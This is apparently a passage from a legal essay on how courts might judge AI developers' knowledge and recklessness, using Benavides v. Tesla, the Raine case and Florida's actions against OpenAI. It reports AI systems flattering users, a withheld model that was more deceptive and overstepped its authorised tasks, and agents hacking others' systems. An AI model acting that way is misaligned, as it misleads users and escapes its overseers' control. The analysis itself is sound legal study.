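A published specification may describe what a company hopes its model will do rather than what the model does. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users. The specification accurately reflected one of OpenAI's aims but described the model's actual behaviour poorly.

Companies also know that customers, journalists and regulators will read these documents, so they have a reason to include attractive principles that they do little to enforce. An internal standard such as Meta's is often more revealing, because the company did not expect the public to see it. Investigators therefore tend to want the internal versions too, and Florida has demanded policies from OpenAI.

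A company cannot treat its specification as a statement of intent only when that is convenient. The Raines quote Altman saying in an interview that OpenAI writes the Model Spec to show people how it intends the model to behave. If OpenAI relies on the ban on enabling self-harm to show good intentions, the family can fairly rely on the instruction never to quit the conversation. Both rules are evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but they don't prove what it trained the model to do.

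A published rule can also matter as a promise. If a developer tells parents that its chatbot will refuse to discuss extreme diets, but its own tests show that the chatbot usually discusses them, the parents may have a claim that the developer misled them. They would not have to prove that the developer wanted any child to follow the chatbot's advice.

### Fixes made after the harm

xAI removed its instruction about politically incorrect claims, and Meta removed its passages about children. It is tempting to treat such changes as confessions, but American courts restrict this. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies when someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A claimant can't use the measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

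The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of helping the people suing them, and partly because a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault. The official notes to the rule quote a Victorian judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

The rule has exceptions. If the developer of the homework chatbot claims that it could not have filtered out dangerous diet advice, the girl's lawyers may show that it installed such a filter a month later. The rule applies only to the fix, so the original text can still be used as evidence. A claimant could show a jury Meta's standards as they stood before Reuters asked about them, even if the judge did not allow their later removal to be used as proof of fault.

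The Raine case is in a state court, where California's own rule applies. That rule excludes later fixes as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines are suing for both negligence and strict liability. If their strict liability claims reach a jury, the jurors might hear about a later fix as evidence that ChatGPT's design was defective, but be told not to treat it as evidence that OpenAI was negligent. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the family could lose those claims and the chance to use the fixes as evidence for them.

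The family also argues that OpenAI's failure to bring back the 2022 refusal rule reveals its true motives. The rule on later fixes does not obviously block this argument, because leaving a policy unchanged is not a remedial measure. The argument is still weak if OpenAI had good reasons to think a flat refusal was worse for people in crisis.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. The family has a good argument for using this statement, because it describes what OpenAI already knew and is not itself a fix. It would help them much more if they could show that OpenAI learned this before April 2025.

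The date of the injury also determines which changes count as later fixes. OpenAI announced parental controls in the weeks after the Raines sued, so in their case the controls came after the death. Another of the coordinated cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in its conversations with him. The controls existed by then, so the rule on later fixes would not prevent his family from using them to show that OpenAI knew about the danger to teenagers. OpenAI could use the same controls to show that it had been trying to reduce that danger.

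## Known failures and the decision to release

A fix or a rewritten policy can show what a company knew, but a claimant who alleges recklessness must also show that people at the company released the product, or kept it running, despite what they knew. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness has four elements, and a company's files may contain evidence for and against each.

| Element | Records that help to prove it | Records that help to rebut it |
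| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious risk | Test results with a high failure rate, reports of injuries | Samples of real conversations in which the failure was rare or mild |
| Awareness | A report that a decision-maker opened or answered, a warning sent to the company | Briefings that left the problem out, if nobody arranged the omission |
| No good reason | An estimate that a fix was quick and cheap, a rival product that already had it | Trials in which the fix failed or caused other harm |
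| Gross departure from proper conduct | A launch that broke the company's own rules | Outside review, a small first release, prompt correction |

A Florida jury's 2025 verdict against Tesla illustrates how these elements work in practice. The product was a car, but the claimants' case depended on a known kind of misuse, earlier warnings and a safeguard the company had left out.

### Benavides v. Tesla

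On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, a set of features that steer the car and control its speed while the driver watches the road. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian. It gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

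Tesla had received warnings about this kind of accident. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. It told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer, the steering feature, only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could turn it on elsewhere.

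In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, respectively. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

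Those punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Florida defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety. The word "indifference" makes this slightly looser than the Model Penal Code's test, which always requires awareness. But in car design cases, Florida courts also require a disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

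### Estimating the risk

A chatbot developer can often measure the danger of its product more closely than a carmaker can, because it can test the model thousands of times and study real conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published figures from both methods in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users Sam Altman reported that month.

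OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. It is tempting to combine the updated model's 9% failure rate with the number of users:

1,200,000 × 0.09 = 108,000

But this does not mean that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

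- OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. This makes 108,000 too high, perhaps by a lot.
- The 1.2 million are people, while the 9% refers to test conversations. Someone in crisis might have forty conversations in a week, which could make the figure too low.
- An answer could fail by missing any of several requirements. Leaving out a helpline number is much less serious than explaining a method.
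- OpenAI can count only the users whose messages its systems recognise as signs of suicidal planning, and it cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to measure.

The crisis chatbot calculation in the section on aggregation worked only because its two invented figures referred to the same kind of conversation. To get a usable estimate for a real service, a developer would have to grade a random sample of its conversations. Suppose the service has a million conversations a week with people who seem to be planning suicide. Clinicians read a random 2,000 of them and judge that the chatbot gave dangerous answers in 12, or 0.6%. From that sample, the true rate is probably between about 0.3% and 1%, which would mean 3,000 to 10,000 dangerous conversations a week. That range is wide, but even its low end is too high for a manager who has seen it to call the risk remote.

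OpenAI studied real use to some extent. It estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory answers about self-harm by 65%, but did not publish the starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. OpenAI presumably had an estimate of the starting rate, and a claimant's lawyers would ask for it.

The published figures don't make the update look reckless, because it did better than the version it replaced and holding it back would have left people with worse answers. The figures are more relevant to the decision to keep the older models running, and to whether OpenAI could have handled these conversations more safely. They also show that by 27 October 2025 OpenAI knew that very many people in crisis were using ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence of what it knew in April 2025, when Adam Raine died.

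### How specific must the awareness be?

Developers know that their models sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted. It is much harder to say whether that knowledge counts as awareness of the particular failure that hurt someone.

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, partly because they assume that a system that sounds human will act like a human. Developers know to expect surprising behaviour, and with enough time and money they could find out much more about what might go wrong. Rane would therefore base responsibility on how each party behaved, given what it knew about the system's tendencies. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than people. Evidence in the developer's favour would include tests by independent experts on a representative range of real uses.

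This is a good argument for negligence liability. A company that knows its models may surprise it has a reason to test them before release and watch them closely afterwards. Similarly, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that serious misuse of AI is easier to call foreseeable because many experts have warned about it and many developers acknowledge the risk.

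Rane's point is too broad to prove recklessness, however. If knowing that models sometimes fail were enough, even the most careful developer would meet the awareness element at every release, and the companies that published the frankest warnings would be the easiest to convict. The judge in *Walters* rejected a similar argument about negligence.

It would be just as unreasonable to require a warning about the exact event. No developer will ever have a report predicting that a certain girl will ask a certain question on a Tuesday night. What matters is whether the company was aware of a risk of this kind of harm, even if it did not know how the harm would come about. The homework chatbot that recommended dangerous fasts shows the difference:

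| What the managers knew at launch | What it could support |
| --- | --- |
| Language models make unexpected mistakes | Negligence, if they did not test the chatbot |
| Chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice | Negligence, and recklessness only if they had a reason to think this chatbot was likely to do it |
| In tests, this chatbot recommended dangerous fasts to teenagers in 3 of 100 conversations | Recklessness, if they had no good reason to go ahead |

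General awareness may be enough when almost any mistake would be serious. If a company lets an untested language model set the doses on insulin pumps, it is aware of a risk of death even without a report of dosing errors, because it knows that the model makes unpredictable mistakes and that a wrong dose can kill. Two of the questions Rane would have courts ask fit this case well: whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in this use, and whether a human could override the model.

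On this view, the warnings to Tesla were specific enough. The NTSB had raised both problems that combined in the crash, inattentive drivers and the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, though nobody had told the company about Card Sound Road or dropped phones. Tesla also objected that other Autopilot accidents were too different from McGee's for the jury to hear about them. Judge Beth Bloom admitted the evidence, according to Hanson Bridgett.

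Tesla also had data on McGee himself. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. However, the logs do not prove that anyone at Tesla knew about it. When Bloom explained before the trial why a jury could award punitive damages, she relied on the NTSB's warning, Tesla's public statements and evidence that the company could have fixed the problem. She did not mention the strikeouts.

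The public statements are harder to interpret. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that within about a year human intervention would make its cars less safe. Such remarks may have led drivers to trust Autopilot too much, but an executive who sincerely believes in a product is less likely to be consciously disregarding its dangers. But Musk also said in the same remarks that Autopilot would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months, so he evidently did not think drivers could stop paying attention yet.

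Bloom's explanation refers to what Tesla knew but does not identify who decided against restricting Autopilot. California's rule on managing agents would have required more than the company's knowledge.

### Reasons for going ahead

A company that knew about a serious risk may still have had a good reason to take it. The claimants in *Benavides* said Tesla could have used geofencing, which stops a feature from working outside approved places. They pointed out that General Motors already did this with Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system. Their expert Alan Moore said Tesla had the technology to stop Autopilot from working on the road where McGee crashed. He also suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns. The claimants said Tesla delayed fixing the problem because it wanted data from its customers' driving.

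Tesla replied that its design was state of the art in 2019, and that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use such features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that driver assistance could save thousands of lives and that some of the missing safeguards would have been dangerous. It argues that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind.

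The argument about braking is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to geofencing. Drivers on rural roads would have had to steer for themselves, which would have caused more deaths only if they were safer with Autopilot than without it. Saving lives is a good reason to sell driver assistance, but the claimants were not asking Tesla to stop selling it. A court should compare the product with the safer version that the company could have released, rather than with no product.

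A safer chatbot may be less useful. A filter that stops the homework chatbot from recommending fasts might also block questions about Ramadan or a biology exercise on starvation. Retraining the model might preserve those answers but take three months. If the managers had launched the chatbot without either fix, the time needed for retraining would not fully excuse them, because they could have used the filter in the meantime. They would have a better excuse if they had tried the filter and found that it also blocked advice to see a doctor.

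Competitors' practices can support either side. If one rival has a safeguard, that shows the safeguard is possible, but if nobody in the industry has it, that suggests it was not yet normal practice. The Chamber relies on industry custom, and the claimants relied on General Motors. AI developers may also say that a rival was about to launch, but this explains their hurry and doesn't make the product less dangerous. A better argument is that users would otherwise have gone to a more dangerous chatbot, though the developer would need evidence that the rival's model did worse on comparable tests.

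### How far below proper conduct?

In February 2025, six months before the *Benavides* verdict, a Florida appeals court refused to let another claimant seek punitive damages over Autopilot. In *Tesla v. Banner*, the court found that the features were state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that the record did not show Tesla knew they were likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. Bloom did not follow *Banner*, noting that it was at an earlier stage and that its record apparently lacked the evidence she had that Tesla knew about the danger, that other manufacturers could avoid it, and that Tesla could have fixed it.

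The Chamber argues that a federal judge must follow a Florida appeals court's reading of Florida law unless the state's supreme court would probably disagree. It also argues that meeting industry standards should rule out punitive damages, because a company that meets them has not departed far from accepted conduct. The second argument is a serious one for a carmaker, since cars have had detailed safety standards for decades. Chatbots have far fewer, so a court would probably give more weight to the developer's own launch rules. A developer that breaks its own rules to meet a deadline will struggle to defend itself, but it would be wrong to treat a developer more leniently because it has no rules.

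Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

Part of the appeal concerns the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensation. Bloom tripled the jury's $129 million valuation of the total losses, giving a limit of $387 million. The Chamber would triple only Tesla's 33% share, $42.57 million, giving a limit of $127.71 million. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, Tesla would save about $72 million even if the finding of gross negligence stands. The Chamber also argues that the award is unconstitutionally large.

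Verdicts like this are uncommon. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused to settle the case for $60 million, although it had settled many similar ones. It also settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck before trial (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). When companies settle, no jury decides whether they were reckless, and many of their internal records stay private.

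### When a company holds a model back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters reported that month that the Wall Street Journal had found the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

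OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is good evidence of care, because the company had a standard and applied it. In April 2025, by contrast, it had released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though some testers felt that something was off.

The decision also shows what OpenAI can detect. If one of its later models harms someone by exceeding its authorised tasks, the company could not easily argue that nobody knew how to test for that. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If that model harmed someone, its score on the tests its predecessor had failed would be relevant. A similar score would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, and the company would have to explain why it had released one model and not the other. If the score were much better, it would support OpenAI's claim to have been careful.

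The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra are weaker evidence about other dangers and earlier models. A company that can detect deception may still have no good test for bad medical advice. If OpenAI introduced a test in the summer of 2026, it does not show what the company knew when it released a model in 2025.

If one developer withholds a model because of a fault, that decision might help a claimant against a competitor that released a model with the same fault, because the competitor looks worse by comparison. But the two companies may test for different things, so the claimant would need to show that the faults were alike.

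### Would liability discourage testing?

If companies are liable for the dangers they know about, they have a reason not to look for them. If testers discover the fasting advice, their managers must fix it, delay the launch or risk a finding of recklessness, whereas without testing they risk only a finding of negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is especially worrying because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks.

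Some invented numbers show when this is likely to happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has a serious fault, and a test that costs $0.1 million always finds such a fault. If the company releases a faulty chatbot, it pays $20 million in compensation, plus $60 million in punitive damages if it knew about the fault.

| What the developer does | Expected cost if a fix costs $1 million | Expected cost if a fix costs $50 million |
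| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Tests, and fixes any fault | $0.2 million | $5.1 million |
| Tests, and releases the chatbot anyway | $8.1 million | $8.1 million |

Testing saves a company money when a fault is cheap to fix, because the company has to pay compensation for negligence even if it never knew about the fault. Not testing is cheapest only when the fix is very expensive. Expensive fixes may be common with AI, because engineers often don't know how to remove a fault without damaging something else.

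The rule on wilful blindness removes some of the advantage of not testing, since it could apply to a manager who cancels a test to avoid confirming her suspicions. She could have checked how the current model answers a set of questions. But a company that discourages curiosity may have many managers who never suspected anything.

Ramakrishnan suggests a change to negligence law that would also help. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. The developer would then get less protection from missing test records. This would not establish that the developer was reckless, though, and Ramakrishnan thinks regulation before release is also necessary.

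Some laws now require developers to investigate certain dangers or to report what goes wrong.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Testing and publication | Reporting incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
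| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish and follow similar safety plans | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Developers evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce serious risks | Without undue delay |

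These duties give developers less reason to stay ignorant. Under the EU rules, a developer that skips a required evaluation has broken the law whatever the evaluation would have found. Skipping it deliberately is also evidence of wilful blindness. SB 53 is weaker here because developers largely write their own frameworks and it does not require independent testers. But if a framework promises a certain test, a claimant can compare that promise with what the company did.

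The American laws cover only a small part of what can go wrong. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Rane says it covers "an incomplete slice of AI use". The EU's broader definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, but under these rules only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report one.

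None of these laws would therefore require a small company to check whether the homework chatbot tells teenagers to fast before the company launches it. The company's main legal reason to check would be the risk of an ordinary negligence claim, in which not having checked is no defence.

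## Dividing fault among developer, deployer and user

A small company that sells a homework chatbot may rent the model from a large developer and add its own system prompt. If the chatbot hurts someone, the evidence of what each company knew is in that company's own files, and the user who typed the request may also be at fault.

The developer knows how the model behaved in tests and can retrain it or stop supplying it. The deployer writes the system prompt, decides who can use the product and receives the complaints. The user supplies the request and may be the only person who knows what it is for. A developer that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does, also has the deployer's knowledge. According to the guide in Just Security, companies that run a chatbot are more exposed to liability for a user's crimes than companies that only build models, partly because they may be able to see how people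 use it.

A civil jury can split the cost of an injury, as the jury in *Benavides* did when it held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. A criminal court instead considers each defendant's own conduct and mental state, so the user's guilt does not clear the developer or the deployer, and recklessness by one of those companies does not make the other reckless.

### A companion app on another company's model

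Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a company that runs a companion app, in which people chat with an invented friend. The app's system prompt includes the instruction "Always take the user's side." When users make threats, the model encourages them in 30% of conversations with that prompt and 1% without it. A man tells his companion that he is going to break the arm of his ex-girlfriend's new boyfriend. The companion replies that the boyfriend has it coming, and the man attacks him the next day.

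The man is guilty of assault whatever the companion said. Whether either company was reckless depends on facts that the conversation does not show.

| What the developer did | What the deployer did | Who may be reckless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the 30% figure in tests, kept it quiet and sold the model for companion apps | Asked about threats and believed the developer's assurance that the model handled them safely | The developer |
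| Reported the figure, banned prompts of this kind and supplied a filter | Read the report, used the prompt anyway and switched off the filter because it spoiled the mood | The deployer |
| Did the same, then learned that the deployer was ignoring the ban and kept supplying the model | Did the same | Both |
| Never tested prompts of this kind | Never considered that users might make threats | Neither, though both may be negligent |

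The developer may also know the 30% figure but not know that anyone uses such a prompt, while the deployer knows its prompt but not the figure. If employees of a single company had known these facts, a court following *Bank of New England* could have combined them, but aggregation does not obviously extend to two companies that do business with each other.

### What warnings and contracts change

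A warning can give the deployer the awareness that recklessness requires, but only if it is specific. A warning in the documentation that the model "may produce harmful content" adds almost nothing to what every deployer already knows. But a warning that prompts like "always take the user's side" raise the failure rate from 1% to 30% can make the deployer aware of that risk, once somebody with authority over the app has read it.

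A developer that warns the deployer about a danger still knows about it, but can argue in its defence that it had good reason to rely on the deployer to deal with the problem. That defence weakens if the developer learns that the deployer has done nothing.

Contract terms work in several ways:

- A ban on certain uses is evidence that the developer did not want them. It is weak evidence if the developer never enforces the ban.
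- A duty to report incidents sends knowledge back to the developer. After the third report of a companion encouraging violence, the developer can't say that it knew only its test results.
- A right to inspect the deployer's logs gives the developer a way to find out what is happening. If its staff strongly suspect a problem and deliberately don't look, that may be wilful blindness.
- An indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses, changes who pays. It does not change what anyone knew, although a clause about one particular danger suggests that both companies had discussed it.

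In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, alleging that the app contributed to her son's death. She also sued Google, which had invested heavily in the company, according to Courthouse News. Mondaq reports that the complaint accuses Google of helping to develop and distribute the platform. Google replied that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss various claims on that ground, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). A ruling on whether to dismiss claims does not decide what either company knew.

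### Florida's criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Twelve days later he opened a criminal investigation, after prosecutors had initially reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said the chatbot had advised Ikner on what type of gun and ammunition to use and whether a gun would be useful at short range. Newsday reports that Uthmeier said the chatbot had also advised Ikner on the time and place that would allow for the most potential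 victims.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy and said the company was not responsible. She said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet, and that "it did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She added that OpenAI had proactively shared information with law enforcement and was cooperating.

Uthmeier's legal theory is that OpenAI may have aided and abetted the crime. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as responsible for it as the person who commits it. The announcement also lists what prosecutors demanded from OpenAI by subpoena:

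- Policies and internal training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes. The demand covers 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 and includes the date of every change.
- Organisation charts naming executives, directors, department heads or senior managers on three dates: 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and the day of the shooting.
- A list of everyone working on ChatGPT on those dates, with their departments and titles or roles.
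- Everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting.

In Florida's demand to OpenAI, "internal training materials" most naturally means materials for training staff, but Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes the demand as concerning how the company trained its model. A staff manual can show what employees should have reported, while model training records can show what the company taught ChatGPT to do.

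The organisation charts would help prosecutors use the identification doctrine, because they show who was senior enough for their knowledge to count as OpenAI's. The policies and their dates could show when the company first addressed users who threatened violence. But the published list does not include test results, incident logs or messages between employees, which would be the best evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT might help a user plan a shooting.

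### The civil suit and the request for an injunction

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's complaint describes the conversations in more detail, partly by quoting a lawsuit that a victim's widow had filed in May. It alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious, and when the student union was busiest. Less than a day before the attack, he allegedly asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly explained how his handgun worked.

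The complaint quotes an answer from ChatGPT that describes the student union as busy on Friday evenings, but the attack happened on a Thursday shortly before lunch. To show that ChatGPT influenced the timing, prosecutors would need a different passage from the logs.

Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including unfair trade practices, gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance. None requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to commit a crime. Even for gross negligence, the state alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have been aware" of the danger, and "should have been aware" describes ordinary negligence.

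After a summer in federal court, the case returned to state court in September, when a federal judge ruled that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. He also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion, in which Uthmeier claims that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such an order: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This overstates Altman's position, because he had supported a slowdown across the industry, not a court order against his company alone.

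*Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked into other organisations' systems, sometimes without the company's knowledge. When a developer doesn't know what its agent is doing, the incident is poor evidence that the developer intended the result. It is better evidence for an injunction, because a court deciding whether to restrict future conduct is more concerned with whether OpenAI can control its systems than with what it intended.

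The criminal investigation was still open when Florida announced the civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By early December 2026 Florida had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff, and there was no public report of a ruling on the injunction. In the widow's separate federal case, OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, which she disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

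### "If ChatGPT were a person"

Announcing the criminal investigation, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". This is a claim about what the chatbot did, but whether a person would face murder charges for the same conduct depends on what that person was thinking.

A shop assistant who explains how a handgun works is not an accomplice to murder merely because the customer later shoots someone. A friend who had heard every question Ikner allegedly asked would have had strong reason to suspect a plan, and answering the last one might well have been reckless. But under the usual American rule, knowing about the crime would not be enough to make the friend guilty of aiding the murders. Just Security describes the rule as requiring an intentional act to further the crime, done with the purpose of seeing it succeed.

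Under the same distinction, OpenAI's reply is only partly right. ChatGPT could have helped Ikner without encouraging him, and its help can count even if he could have got it elsewhere. Someone who drives a robber to a bank is at fault even if the robber could have taken a bus, but only if the driver knows where they are going and why. Florida's civil complaint does not allege that anyone at OpenAI had read Ikner's conversations before the shooting.

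### Looking for the purpose inside OpenAI

Under the identification doctrine, prosecutors would need to show that a senior person at the company wanted the chatbot to help with the shooting. Under the American rule from *New York Central*, an ordinary employee may be enough, but that employee must still have had the same purpose. Florida has not made public any evidence that any employee had it.

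The civil complaint's most personal allegation is that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, because he wanted to launch it before a rival model from Google. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If true, the allegation suggests that Altman was in a hurry and perhaps reckless, but not that he wanted to help murderers. Florida would also have to link the launch to Ikner's conversations, because he is not among the five people the complaint names as GPT-4o users.

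Aggregating what different teams know doesn't help show a purpose either, because it combines only their knowledge. If one team knew that ChatGPT sometimes gives advice about crimes and another knew that some users are violent, they would together know only of a general danger.

The corporate culture doctrine is more promising in principle, because a company can build its whole business around helping criminals. Just Security compares two American prosecutions that suggest which companies the doctrine might cover.

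Staff at Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, edited the advertisements to remove explicit wording, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators and limited how many reports of child exploitation it sent to the authorities. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it had continued after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that they could prove intent.

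The guide draws three factors from these cases: how detailed the help was, whether the company gave it mainly to criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. On the last two, OpenAI looks much more like FedEx, since it offers everyone the same chatbot, which most people use for ordinary purposes.

Florida has a better argument about how detailed the help was. FedEx carried a parcel without knowing much about the buyer, while ChatGPT allegedly answered one man's questions about his gun, his ammunition and his university. But detailed help was good evidence against Backpage because employees gave it, and a person who rewrites an advertisement for prostitution knows what it is for. It is weaker evidence of what an AI company knew, because a model can tailor an answer to a user without anyone at the company knowing about the conversation.

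Prosecutors could instead try to treat ChatGPT as something like an employee and attribute its purpose to OpenAI. According to Just Security, courts may one day have to decide whether an AI system was acting within the scope of its "employment". This approach might make ChatGPT's answers OpenAI's own acts, but prosecutors would still have to prove that ChatGPT's purpose was to help the shooting succeed. The answers in the complaint look more like those of a system that tries to be useful to whoever is asking.

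### Would recklessness fit better?

An accusation of reckless facilitation would fit the facts better. The claim would be that OpenAI consciously took a serious and unjustified risk of helping someone commit murder. It would not require anyone at the company to have wanted the shooting or heard of Ikner. It would raise the usual questions about what decision-makers knew and why they went ahead.

To show that OpenAI was aware of the risk, Florida's civil complaint relies on the 2023 GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". This shows only general awareness. A test report from before April 2025 showing that ChatGPT had helped someone plan a campus shooting would be much stronger evidence.

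The case could be stronger for a later attack. The complaint cites a journalist who simulated planning a mass shooting in 2026 and found that ChatGPT would still recommend a rifle. If that is accurate, OpenAI already knew about the FSU shooting when its chatbot gave that answer. The test is weak evidence of what the company knew a year earlier.

Whether OpenAI had a good reason for going ahead depends on which safeguard it left out. The widow's lawsuit argues that ChatGPT should have alerted someone that police might need to investigate. Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot every week and 20 of them are planning an attack. A detector finds all 20, but it also wrongly flags one user in 10,000:

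500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000

For each real attacker, there would be about 2,500 novelists, worried students and people making bad jokes. Trained staff could check the conversations before calling the police, but they would have to read tens of thousands of private chats a week and would still make mistakes.

A simpler safeguard would be for the chatbot to stop answering questions about guns and crowded buildings once the user has asked how many deaths would make him notorious. A novelist flagged by mistake would then lose one answer rather than get a visit from the police. If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT failed to connect such questions and could have fixed this, it would find it hard to justify not doing so.

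### Florida's proposed criminal penalties

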